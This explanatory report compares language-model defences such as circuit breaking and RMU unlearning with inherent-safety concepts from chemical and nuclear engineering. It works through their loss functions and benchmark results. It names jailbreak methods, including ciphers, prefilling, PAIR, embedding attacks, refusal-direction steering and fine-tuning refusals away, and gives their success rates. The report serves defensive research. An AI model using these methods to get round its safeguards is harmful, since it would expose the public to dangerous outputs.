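# Can editing a language model's internals count as inherent safety, or is it another protective layer?

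## The claim that a model's hazards can be removed

Circuit breaking is a method for making large language models harder to misuse. Developers retrain a finished model so that whenever it begins a harmful answer, its internal activity is disrupted and the answer breaks down. Several other methods also change the model itself. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, and data filtering removes the material before training starts. More familiar defences work outside the model, checking its inputs and outputs.

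In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breaking and claimed that it makes models "intrinsically safer" by removing "intrinsic model hazards", by which they meant a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. They contrasted this with two older defences. Adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to resist those attacks, removes specific vulnerabilities. Input filters, which screen requests before they reach the model, reduce its exposure to attack.

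The sentence that makes the claim cites Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and uses the vocabulary of safety engineering. Safety engineers have long distinguished between removing a hazard and guarding against it. They would call a plant that stores no toxic gas inherently safe from toxic gas leaks, because it has no gas to leak. Storing the gas behind good valves only guards against a leak, since the valves can fail. If Zou and colleagues meant their words literally, a model with circuit breakers resembles the plant that stores no gas, and one can check whether it does.

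An attacker can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, but Zou and colleagues argue that the internal state that produces the harmful answer is independent of the attack. A defence that acts on this state therefore needs no list of attacks and only has to cover a well-defined set of outputs. In their experiments on Meta's model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine attacks and one condition with no attack. These results support the claim that the defence works across different attacks. A barrier that every attack has to pass is a very good barrier, but showing that the hazard has been removed would take evidence that none of it remains behind the barrier.

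Zou and colleagues also mix the language of removal with the language of barriers. Their abstract presents the method as a step towards "reliable safeguards", and they suggest pairing it with a detector that reads the model's internal activity, to get "multiple layers of defense". They limit their claim to single-turn conversations and to attacks that seek content a model should never produce.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

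The scheme behind the claim is older than circuit breaking. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took it over from general risk analysis, and Hendrycks is also the last author of the circuit-breaking paper. They defined a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to its damaging effects. Risk comes from all of these together:

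Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The equation is notional. "Hazard" stands for how severe and how prevalent the danger is, and the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact.

Their example is a chemical plant that might leak. The owner can reduce the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building the plant far from any town, and reduce the workers' vulnerability by giving them protective clothing. All three measures lower the risk, but only the first changes the chemicals in the plant.

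If a language model can write a workable procedure for growing a dangerous pathogen, that ability is the hazard, whether or not anyone asks for the procedure. A filter that blocks suspicious requests reduces exposure, and training the model against a known trick, such as putting the request in Morse code, reduces vulnerability. If the model lacked the ability, the developer would need neither measure for this danger.

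Zou and colleagues' version of the plant analogy changes the meanings of "exposure" and "hazard". At the plant, exposure means people near the chemical. In their version, it means attackers reaching the model, which leaves out the people whom the answer might eventually hurt. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, reduces "inherent model hazards", and their examples were tendencies such as power-seeking and dishonesty. Zou and colleagues applied nearly the same label to an ability, and wrote "removing" where the earlier paper had "reduces". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with three co-authors, contains a still earlier version of the scheme and also claims only that alignment makes systems "inherently less hazardous". In its example of a wet floor, a fan reduces the hazard by drying the floor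 sooner, while a warning sign only keeps people off it.

Whether a model's hazards can be removed depends largely on what counts as a hazard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. Under that definition, whatever stops the event removes the hazard, so a good enough input filter would remove it. In process safety, a hazard is a property of a material or process, present even if no harm ever follows. The 2024 claim is interesting only under the process-safety definition, which also fits its wording, since the claim is about an ability and an ability is a property.

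### What there is to change inside a model

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units arranged in connected layers. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights in response to the network's mistakes. When the trained model receives text, the text produces a pattern of activity in one layer, which produces another pattern in the next, and so on until the model produces an output. These patterns are the model's representations. While the model is in use, its weights stay fixed, but its representations differ with every input. Circuit breaking changes the weights to change certain representations.

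Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it its general knowledge, including any dangerous knowledge the text contained. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning is often used for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, usually with the help of human ratings of its answers. Refusal training leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place, so the model can still compose the harmful answer but has learned to refuse instead.

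That leaves the model open to jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several, including writing the request in a cipher, translating it into a language rare in the training data, and splitting the task into steps that each look harmless. One crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Adversarial training helps, but developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it.

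In a cruder attack called prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the refusal-trained Llama-3 model complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when nobody attacked it and 84.9% under prefilling. With circuit breakers, it complied with only 3.3% under prefilling, so circuit breaking evidently affects more than the opening words of a reply.

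Who holds the weights also matters. With a closed model, the company runs the system on its own computers, and users can only send requests or sometimes fine-tune it under the company's supervision. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it in private and alter it, for example by fine-tuning the refusals away or deleting the code that checks the output. A claim of removal is harder to support for an open-weight model because attackers have the same access to its internals as the people who made it safe.

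### A test for dangerous knowledge

Showing that a model has lost dangerous knowledge requires a test for that knowledge, but nobody can responsibly publish an exam on building bioweapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The published version has 3,668 questions with four options each, so guessing yields about 25%. On the first release, the open-weight model Yi-34B correctly answered 76.3% of the biology questions and 45.8% of the cybersecurity questions.

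The questions leave out the most dangerous information and instead cover prerequisite knowledge, neighbouring topics or single components as proxies for it. For instance, research on making known pathogens more dangerous is a step towards developing new ones. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can cover one of these without describing the whole weapon. This approach assumes that a model that has lost the related knowledge has also lost the most dangerous knowledge.

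Li and colleagues tested that assumption in biology. Before and after unlearning, they gave two models 122 questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Each time, the models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge, although both sets were multiple-choice and would share any weakness of that format.

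A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge, but the model may have knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Li and colleagues raised this possibility and ran further tests for it.

Li and colleagues also made their own version of the 2024 claim. They wrote that unlearned models have "higher inherent safety" because even a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it does not contain. They treated the knowledge as the hazard, whereas Zou and colleagues treated the ability to produce the output as the hazard. A model that kept the knowledge but lost every means of expressing it would therefore be free of the hazard Zou and colleagues named, but would still have the one Li and colleagues named.

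Li and colleagues made their claim for closed models, and conceded that their method does not stop people from retraining the knowledge into an open one. An engineer would find this odd, because safety that depends on who has access usually comes from a protective layer. But a hazard that has been removed can also be put back, so the possibility of retraining doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the model. A fair test has to compare the effort of restoring the knowledge with the effort of teaching it to a model that never had it.

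### Inherently safe design in machine learning

The engineers' idea had entered machine learning some years before. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) looked for machine-learning counterparts to four general safety strategies. One of them, inherently safe design, means excluding a potential hazard from the system instead of controlling it, as in an airship built without hydrogen. Equipment that keeps hydrogen from igniting might also prevent a fire, but the hydrogen would still be on board. The other three strategies leave the hazard in place and rely on safety margins, devices such as fuses that make a failure harmless, or procedures such as audits and warnings.

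Varshney was concerned with models that help to decide on loans, diagnoses and prison sentences. A complex model can pick up a quirk in its training data without anybody noticing, then make errors when conditions change. Varshney proposed two ways of designing out this hazard. Developers can use only models that people can interpret, so that someone can spot the quirk and exclude it, or they can leave out input features that have no causal relation to the outcome. Either may reduce accuracy on standard tests.

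Varshney and Alemzadeh argued in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) that interpreting and repairing an opaque model after the fact does not assure safety through inherently safe design, because the interpretation is not the rule the model uses to decide. Circuit breaking partly escapes this objection because it retrains the weights that generate the output. But the model is still opaque after the repair. Nobody can read through eight billion weights and see that an ability is gone, the way one can look into a tank and see that it is empty. The evidence has to come from tests, which can miss things.

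A developer who has removed a hazard no longer has to guard against it, but one who has only blocked it must test the block again whenever somebody finds a new attack or retrains the model, repair it when a test fails, and keep other safeguards in place in the meantime. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify calling a system acceptably safe, keeps the traditional order of eliminating hazards where possible and otherwise making the harm less likely or less severe. It gives training on human feedback as a case where a risk of jailbreaks remains. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, adds that a design without points of hazard reduces the need for risk control, and that AI research gives too little attention to design at this level. A developer who classes circuit breaking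 as elimination has a reason to drop filters and monitoring, which would leave no other safeguard if the hazard is still there and the block fails.

The mistake would do the most harm with open-weight models. If a block fails in a closed model, the company can replace it for all users at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers of open-weight models cannot recall the weights once they are public, or ensure that anyone installs an update. They therefore cannot reliably maintain a block that needs upkeep.

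## What engineers mean by inherent safety

Two disasters shaped how process engineers distinguish removing a hazard from guarding against it. In June 1974 a temporary pipe gave way at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. The plant kept cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, hot and under pressure, and a cloud of it escaped and exploded, killing 28 people and injuring 36. Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more interested in the tonnes of cyclohexane in the plant than in the need for a better pipe, though that was also a reasonable conclusion to draw.

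In 1977 Kletz gave a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) recounts that Kletz questioned the habit of storing large quantities of dangerous material and running processes at high temperatures and pressures. He argued that engineers should try to eliminate a hazard before they design systems to manage it. But in a passage that the process safety engineer Dennis Hendershot reprinted in the magazine CEP (2012), Kletz rejected any ban on large inventories and accepted that good design and operation could keep them under control. He complained that designers had never thought about the size of the inventory.

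Kletz first called this approach "intrinsically safer", but changed the term to "inherently safer" because "intrinsically safe" already described a type of electrical equipment. Zou and colleagues call their models "intrinsically safer", the same term Kletz first used.

The second disaster came in December 1984, when water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction sent a toxic cloud over the city and killed thousands of people. The plant made methyl isocyanate in one step and used it up in another, so storing tonnes of it was convenient but not necessary. The plant had refrigeration to keep the tank cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it, but operators had shut off the refrigeration, the flare was out of service, and the scrubber was overwhelmed. Flixborough had already shown the danger of a large inventory,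 and Bhopal also showed that several safeguards can fail at once.

The following year, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which has since written much of the standard guidance on inherent safety. The third edition of its handbook, *Guidelines for Inherently Safer Chemical Processes* (2020), includes Bhopal as a case study.

### Four strategies and four kinds of control

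CCPS divides inherently safer design into four strategies: substitute, minimize, moderate and simplify. Substituting means using a less hazardous material or reaction. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gave the example of acrylate esters, which manufacturers used to make from acetylene and carbon monoxide using nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound and suspected carcinogen. Most now start from propylene. Propylene still burns, so Hendershot called the newer process inherently safer but not inherently safe.

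Minimizing means keeping less of the hazardous material. A training course by Sandia National Laboratories (2012) describes a Portuguese plant that made phosgene, a poisonous gas. After Dow Chemical took over the plant, engineers sent chlorine through a pipeline as a gas instead of a liquid, which cut the amount in the pipe by 90%. This and other changes reduced the plant's largest single inventory from 50 tonnes to one.

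Moderating means using a material in a weaker form or under milder conditions. In one of Hendershot's cases, a plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water, which shortened the distance a hazardous vapour cloud could travel by a factor of up to ten. Simplifying means removing needless complexity so people have fewer chances to make a mistake. For example, a plant might let a liquid flow by gravity instead of pumping it.

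These categories have loose boundaries. The National Research Council's list counts building a plant far from people as a form of moderation, although the chemicals inside stay the same. Hendrycks and Mazeika counted the same measure as a reduction in exposure. Engineers evidently do not always reserve "inherent" for changes to the hazard itself, so the word is still somewhat imprecise when machine-learning researchers borrow it.

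Inherent safety is one of four kinds of control, alongside passive, active and procedural safety. Hendershot explained all four with a rotary lawn mower, whose hazard is its fast, sharp blade. A string trimmer is an inherent control because it has no blade. The deck that covers the blade is a passive control, which keeps feet out just by being there. A switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle is active, since it has to detect the release and respond. Telling the operator to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural, since it depends on the operator following the instruction.

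In a chemical plant, replacing a flammable solvent with water is an inherent control. A dike, or wall, around a storage tank is passive, a switch that stops the pump when the tank is 90% full is active, and a permit system for welding is procedural. Hendershot listed the four in this order, from most to least reliable, but said the order holds "usually (but not always)". Most plants need all four because no plant eliminates every hazard.

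Under this scheme, a filter that screens requests to a language model is an active control, because it has to detect a bad request, and a company's rules for its users are procedural. Zou and colleagues' claim would put circuit breaking in the inherent class. If circuit breaking does not belong there, it could still be a passive control, which engineers rate highly.

### Eliminating a hazard and reducing it

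Engineers also divide inherently safer measures into two orders, a distinction that now has legal force in California. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* defines a first-order measure as one that eliminates a hazard, and gives the example of replacing a toxic chemical with a non-toxic one that does the same job. A second-order measure makes the hazard less severe, or a release less likely, "without the use of add-on safety devices", for instance by redesigning a hot, high-pressure system to run at ordinary temperatures and pressures. California ranks first-order measures highest, followed by second-order measures, then passive, active and procedural protection.

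Experts disagree about what counts as elimination. CalEPA's *Final Proposed Regulation Text* (2026), for a separate California programme on accidental releases, has nearly the same definitions but a weaker example of a first-order measure, in which a plant replaces a flammable chemical with one that has a lower vapour pressure and a narrower flammable range. The replacement is harder to ignite but can still burn. *IST Concepts and Methodologies for Implementation* (2008), by the safety consultant David Moore, is much stricter. It classes removing a material with no need for a replacement as first-order, and swapping it for a safer material as only second-order.

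Whether a change counts as elimination also depends on how large an area is considered. *Inherently Safer Design Analysis Approaches*, a guide to safety reviews, describes a refinery unit that stores flammable isobutane in five tanks, with interim storage in two vessels near the unit. Removing one of the five tanks counts as second-order because it reduces the amount of isobutane. Removing the interim storage counts as first-order because it eliminates the isobutane stored there, even though the refinery still has plenty elsewhere.

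First-order measures seem to be uncommon. When a chemical engineer calls a design inherently safer, it has usually reduced the hazard rather than eliminated it. Zakaria, Kidam and colleagues (2017), in *The Application of First and Second Orders of Inherent Safety in the Chemical Process Industry*, sorted 502 design improvements and classed only 58, or 12%, as first-order. Another 78% reduced the magnitude of a hazard, and 10% reduced the likelihood of an accident. The cases came from journals, patents, magazines and accident records, so the shares partly reflect what engineers choose to publish. The 12% may also be too high, since it includes every substitution, even those where the new material was only less hazardous.

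Zou and colleagues write of "removing" a hazard, which is a first-order measure, and of being "intrinsically safer," which would also fit a second-order one. Circuit breaking could therefore fail to remove the hazard and still be inherently safer in the ordinary engineering sense, if it made the hazard permanently smaller.

California's definition is even easier to meet, because it allows a second-order measure to reduce only the likelihood of a release. Circuit breaking clearly makes harmful output less likely in the published tests, and it adds no separate device to the model. Whether it qualifies then depends on whether retraining counts as an add-on and whether circuit breaking meets the general definition of inherent safety, which also applies to second-order measures.

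### Two definitions

That general definition comes from the second edition of the CCPS handbook, AIChE's *Inherently Safer Chemical Processes* (2008). The handbook defines a process as inherently safer than one with only passive, active and procedural controls if it reduces or eliminates the hazards of its materials and operations, and the reduction or elimination is "permanent and inseparable". CCPS added that nobody should call such a process "inherently safe" or "absolutely safe", since no chemical process is without risk.

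The 2008 wording does not specify what the reduction must be inseparable from. The California Department of Industrial Relations added "from the material or operation". More helpfully, Hendershot wrote in CEP that safety should be so fundamental to the design that "it cannot be changed or defeated without changing the ..."

A plant can halve its stock of a chemical by installing a smaller tank, or by keeping the large tank and telling operators to fill it halfway. Both methods normally leave the same amount on site, but the second reduction isn't permanent, because a careless or hurried operator can bring the hazard back in an afternoon. In its course, Sandia National Laboratories warned that storing less material requires administrative control.

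A permanent change can still be reversible, however. A factory that has replaced a flammable solvent with water can switch back by changing its process and buying the solvent again, yet engineers still regard the substitution as inherently safer. A language model is harder to judge. Fine-tuning it changes the process in Hendershot's sense, so one could argue that a defence is permanent if only fine-tuning can undo it. But if a little training on harmless text revived a dangerous ability, the hazard would have been in the model all along, as if the factory had kept the solvent on site and merely agreed not to use it.

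A safeguard can be inseparable from a product and still be an add-on. Hendershot gave the example of water-based latex paint, which is inherently safer than solvent-based paint with respect to fire. It is also so mild that microorganisms can grow in it, so manufacturers mix in a biocide. Although the biocide can't be separated from the paint, Hendershot called it an "add-on", and probably a procedural one, because the manufacturer's procedures have to include adding it.

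This example is open to dispute, since a manufacturer also has to follow a procedure to make the paint with water. But the biocide counteracts a hazard the paint would otherwise have, while the water replaces the material that carried the fire hazard. Retraining a finished model to suppress harmful answers looks rather like adding the biocide, and changing the weights does not by itself make the retraining count as inherent safety.

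The later definition began with the US Department of Homeland Security, which saw inherently safer technology as a possible defence against terrorists releasing chemicals. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Formal Definition of IST* (2010), people had complained in every political discussion of the subject that the term had no clear definition. The department asked CCPS for a technical one, and CCPS reviewed the literature and held workshops with process safety experts.

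The resulting 2010 definition describes inherently safer technology as technology that "permanently eliminates or reduces hazards" to avoid or reduce the consequences of incidents. It keeps the condition of permanence and makes the comparison much more specific. Engineers can call a technology inherently safer only by comparing it with a different technology and describing the hazards, their location and the population they might affect. A technology may be inherently safer for one hazard and less safe for another, and may still fall short of what society expects.

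A claim of inherent safety should name the hazard it addresses. In another of Hendershot's examples, replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with high-pressure carbon dioxide makes a process inherently safer with respect to fire but introduces the hazard of high pressure. The claim should also name the population it covers, because a change that protects a plant's neighbours can leave its operators or the people along a delivery route worse off. The same is true of a language model. An edit might protect the public well when made by the company that serves the model, and hardly at all when made by a stranger who downloads it.

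### The reactor that can hold a runaway reaction

Some chemical reactions release heat, which makes them run faster and release more heat. If cooling cannot keep up, the reaction runs away and the pressure climbs. Engineers can install emergency cooling and relief valves, or they can build a reactor strong enough to hold whatever pressure results. In Hendershot's example, the worst runaway reaches 120 pounds per square inch and the reactor can withstand 200.

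The National Research Council used such a reactor to illustrate how engineers disagree about classifying designs. Some would call it inherently safer, while others would call it passive because the high pressure still arises and the vessel only contains it.

There is a decent case for calling the vessel "inherently safer", because it needs no sensor, power supply or alert operator, and nobody can switch off the protection its thick walls give. Zakaria and colleagues in effect agreed, since they counted containment and robust design as forms of moderation. The disagreement affects far more than one unusual reactor. Those two groups made up 60% of their 151 moderation cases, so reclassifying them all as passive would remove about 90 of the 502 inherently safer designs.

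Hendershot classed the strong vessel as passive in 2004, and Sandia National Laboratories also listed robust pressure vessels under passive controls. Moore listed containment under moderation but called it "better described as 'passive'". The CCPS handbook covers "inherently robust process equipment" under simplification, and discusses robust equipment again in a chapter on applying inherent safety to protective layers. The latter treatment may be the most accurate, since making a barrier more robust doesn't remove the hazard.

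The passive side has the better argument, because corrosion can thin the vessel's walls and an engineer can underestimate the worst reaction. If the vessel does burst, everything in it escapes. A stronger vessel also has a drawback that a smaller batch of chemicals does not. Sandia's course points out that total containment raises the pressure at which a vessel bursts, so a stronger vessel may fail less often but more violently.

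In a 2012 article in CEP, Hendershot concluded that whether the reactor was inherent or passive "is not an important issue" so long as the design was appropriate. This is sensible advice for an engineer who has already examined the reactor and its other safeguards, but labels influence which safeguards people build. The National Research Council wrote that active controls will not be necessary if a system that emphasises inherent safety can control the hazard. Someone who wrongly classifies a strong vessel as "inherent" might therefore leave out the relief valve. The Council also warned that adopting one inherently safer process never excuses a plant from managing its other hazards.

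The same dispute applies to circuit breaking. The defence resembles the strong reactor if a harmful answer still begins to form inside the model and the retrained weights then break it up, but it resembles a reactor without the dangerous chemicals if nothing harmful is left to form. A user would see gibberish or a refusal in both cases.

### A stricter usage in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have used the same words more strictly. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1991, drew on Kletz's work and defined an inherent safety characteristic as safety achieved by eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of material and design concept. Reducing the hazard is not enough. For example, a plant with no combustible materials is inherently safe against fire whatever happens in an accident, and no change of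 any kind can make it unsafe in that respect. The IAEA equated inherent safety with "absolute safety" for the specified hazard and called it deterministic, meaning that it does not depend on a low probability of failure.

The drafters also wanted their terms to pass a "sanity test". No definition should classify the Three Mile Island or Chernobyl plants as inherently safe, given the information available before their accidents. They preferred qualitative definitions that anyone who understood a component could apply, because numerical criteria depend on assumptions and computer programs. A language model is hard to judge this way, because even its developers cannot tell by inspecting it whether it is inherently safe.

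The IAEA treats passive safety as a separate category. A passive component needs no external input to operate, but it can still fail through mechanical or structural faults or "willful human interference". The IAEA puts a reactor's pressure boundaries in its most passive category, which has no incoming signals, external power, moving parts or moving fluid. By this definition, the strong chemical reactor is passive.

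The IAEA still recommended the strict usage in 2023. Its *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* describes the 1991 document as the most common reference for classifying passive systems and repeats that document's advice against calling a whole plant or reactor inherently safe without qualification.

The chemical engineers' comparative sense is more useful here than the nuclear standard, because it allows for degrees and so lets us compare methods. Almost any model would fail a rule that no possible change may make it unsafe, since further training can always add dangerous knowledge. It would also be harsh to hold Zou and colleagues to absolute safety just because they wrote "removing".

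### When somebody wants the accident

Kletz was thinking mainly about accidents. Sandia National Laboratories added a corollary for security: "What you don't have can't be stolen, ignited or intentionally released." The corollary is more relevant to language models, since much of the worry about them concerns deliberate misuse.

The difference between inherent and passive safety matters more when someone may attack the plant. An attacker can use explosives to breach a passive safeguard such as a dike around a tank, look for the one weakness that an engineer considered too unlikely to matter, or disable several safeguards together. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attack. Removing the chemical from the plant prevents both accidents and attacks from releasing it.

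Thieves who steal a chemical leave the dike and the alarms behind. Similarly, someone who copies a model's weights gets whatever the weights contain, without the company's filters and monitoring. Circuit breaking and unlearning have an advantage here because their defences are inside the weights and are copied with them, but the thief can then try to defeat those defences in private.

Moore was more cautious about inherent safety as a security measure. It may reduce the consequences of an attack without making the site harder to attack, and other security methods may cost less. Moving a chemical to avoid storing it can even make it less secure. Inherent safety still has a firm advantage where nobody can guard the site, and nobody can guard an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it.

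### Five tests

No single text here gives a checklist for deciding whether a measure is inherently safer. The five tests below are this report's own, drawn from these texts.

1. Does the measure avoid the hazard instead of controlling it? This is Kletz's original distinction. Elimination passes outright, and a real reduction in the hazard passes in part.

2. Is the change permanent and inseparable? The 2008 CCPS definition supplies the words. A change passes if undoing it means altering the process and bringing the hazard back from outside, and fails if the hazard returns when someone relaxes a rule or disables a part.

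3. Does it work without detecting anything? A measure that has to recognise danger before it responds is active, and can fail by not recognising it. Passing this test does not make a measure inherent, because a dike passes too.

4. Does it cap the worst case if every other safeguard fails? The National Research Council observed that inherently safer design can put an absolute upper bound on a release, even if the entire inventory escapes in the worst weather. A tank that holds one tonne cannot release fifty.

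5. Is it safer for a named hazard, compared with a named alternative, for a named population? This comes from the Homeland Security definition. It guards against calling something safer in general when it is safer only in one respect or for one group.

The table below answers the first four questions for measures in a chemical plant. It leaves out the fifth because the answer depends on what the measure is compared with.

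| Measure | Avoids the hazard? | Permanent and inseparable? | Works without detection? | Caps the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in place of a flammable solvent | Yes, for fire | Yes | Yes | Yes, for fire |
| A smaller storage tank | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large tank that operators keep half full | In part | No | No, someone must watch the level | No |
| A reactor that can hold a runaway | No | The strength is, while the steel is sound | Yes | No |
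| A switch that stops the pump | No | No | No | No |

The strong reactor does well on the second and third tests but fails the first and fourth, so engineers can disagree about it in good faith. For a language model, the fourth test may be the most practical, because a researcher can remove the filters, attack the model, retrain it and measure how much harm it can still do.

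## How circuit breaking and unlearning change a model

Zou and colleagues describe circuit breaking as a family of techniques, but most of their published results come from one, representation rerouting. It retrains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal activity it used to, while harmless text still does. They developed it from representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published alongside the WMDP questions. The way both methods train a model suggests what they can and cannot remove.

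### Representation rerouting

Rerouting needs two sets of text. To build the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled their test questions. For Llama-3, which already refuses most harmful requests, they deleted the requests and kept only the answers, because a request would tend to trigger a refusal and the training needs examples of what happens after refusal fails. In a test with six attacks, average attack success was 2.5% with these examples and 5.8% without them.

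The retain set contains text the model should keep handling as before: ordinary conversations, innocent requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of correct refusals. Leaving out the refusals cut attack success to 0.6% but also made the model worse at conversation.

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference. The other gets a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights alongside the model's own, and training adjusts only the adapter. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues put adapters in layers 0 to 20, ran the same text through both copies, and compared their representations at layers 10 and 20.

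A representation is a list of thousands of numbers, and it can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows point the same way. It is 1 if they are aligned, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. On harmful text, training tries to reduce this loss:

Rerouting loss = ReLU(cosine similarity of the original and edited representations)

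ReLU turns any negative number into zero and leaves other numbers alone.

Suppose a harmful sentence produces the representation (3, 4) in the frozen copy and (4, 3) in the edited one. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96, and the edited copy still represents the sentence much as it did before. If further training turns the edited representation to (−4, 3), the similarity becomes (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0 and the loss is zero. Turning it to (−3, −4), directly opposite the frozen representation, would give a similarity of −1, which ReLU converts to zero, so going past a right angle doesn't lower the loss any further.

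The idea is that the later layers have learned to build a harmful answer from activity in the original direction, which they no longer receive. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the activity towards random directions, as RMU does, but on Llama-3 this either failed to train properly or gave weaker protection.

For retained text, the loss is the straight-line distance between the two representations, so it penalises changes in both length and direction. If a harmless sentence's representation moved from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the loss would be √2 (about 1.41), and training would move it back towards (3, 4).

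A schedule sets the balance between the two losses. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight α*t*/2*T*. For Llama-3, α was 10 and training ran for 150 steps, so the weights started at about 10 and 0, reached 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and finished at 5 each. Training therefore focused almost entirely on disrupting the harmful states at first, then increasingly on keeping everything else intact. It took 20 minutes on one GPU.

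### The original results

In 2024 Zou and colleagues tested rerouting on Llama-3-8B and on Mistral-7B, a model of similar size with much weaker refusals. They also tested an existing adversarially trained version of Mistral-7B.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
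| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (Open LLM) | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% |

Capability scores hardly changed, which was the most striking result at the time because earlier defences had usually made models noticeably worse. The adversarially trained Mistral-7B complied 7.8% of the time under GCG, the attack it was trained against, slightly less than the 11.2% for the model with circuit breakers. But it complied 46.9% of the time under prefilling, which it was not trained against, compared with 4.9% for the model with circuit breakers.

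Some of the attacks were stronger than any an ordinary user could attempt. In one, the attacker feeds the model optimised numerical inputs instead of words. In another, the attacker adds directions to the model's internal activity to suppress refusal. On Llama-3, circuit breakers cut the success rate of the first attack from 80.4% to 9.6% and of the second from 91.2% to 8.7%. The method did worst on Mistral-7B against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request to get the model to comply. PAIR still succeeded 23.3% of the time.

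Rerouting also worked outside plain conversation. It cut harmful compliance from 82% to 14% in a Llama-3 agent that attackers forced to begin its reply with a tool call. In a model that accepts images, it cut harmful compliance from 91.0% to 14.3% under an attack that hides instructions in slight changes to the picture. These figures are dated, since the models and attacks are from 2024 or earlier.

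### RMU and its refinements

RMU also trains a model against a frozen copy of itself, with one loss for hazardous text and another for harmless text. Before training starts, the developer picks a random direction *u* of length 1 and a scale *c*, and keeps both fixed throughout. The losses, averaged over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text, are:

Forget loss = ‖new activity − *c*·*u*‖²

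Retain loss = ‖new activity − original activity‖²

The total is the forget loss plus a constant times the retain loss.

Suppose *u* is (0.8, 0.6) and *c* is 50, so the target is (40, 30). If a hazardous token originally produces (3, 4), the forget loss is 37² + 26² = 2,045, and training pushes the activity towards a target ten times as long. The cosine similarity between (3, 4) and (40, 30) is 0.96, so this change would barely affect the rerouting loss. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction will usually be far from the original one, so RMU changes both the direction and the length of the activity.

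On harmless text, shifting one number by 0.1 gives a retain loss of 0.01. Li and colleagues multiplied this loss by 1,200 for the open-weight model Zephyr-7B, so that shift would add 12 to the total loss.

In their first version of the method, Li and colleagues steered activity on hazardous text towards what they took to be the direction of a novice in the subject. They later found that the benefit came from making the activity larger, because later layers struggle to process it, and that a random direction with no meaning worked just as well. This makes it harder to call the result forgetting, because the method didn't depend on making the model resemble someone who doesn't know the subject.

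Li and colleagues applied the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. They took the hazardous text from biology papers and from hacking-related passages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the harmless text from Wikipedia. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the WMDP biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing gives 25% on both. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it fell much further on MMLU subjects close to the hazardous text. It dropped from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, which is no better than guessing, and from 65% to 45% in computer security.

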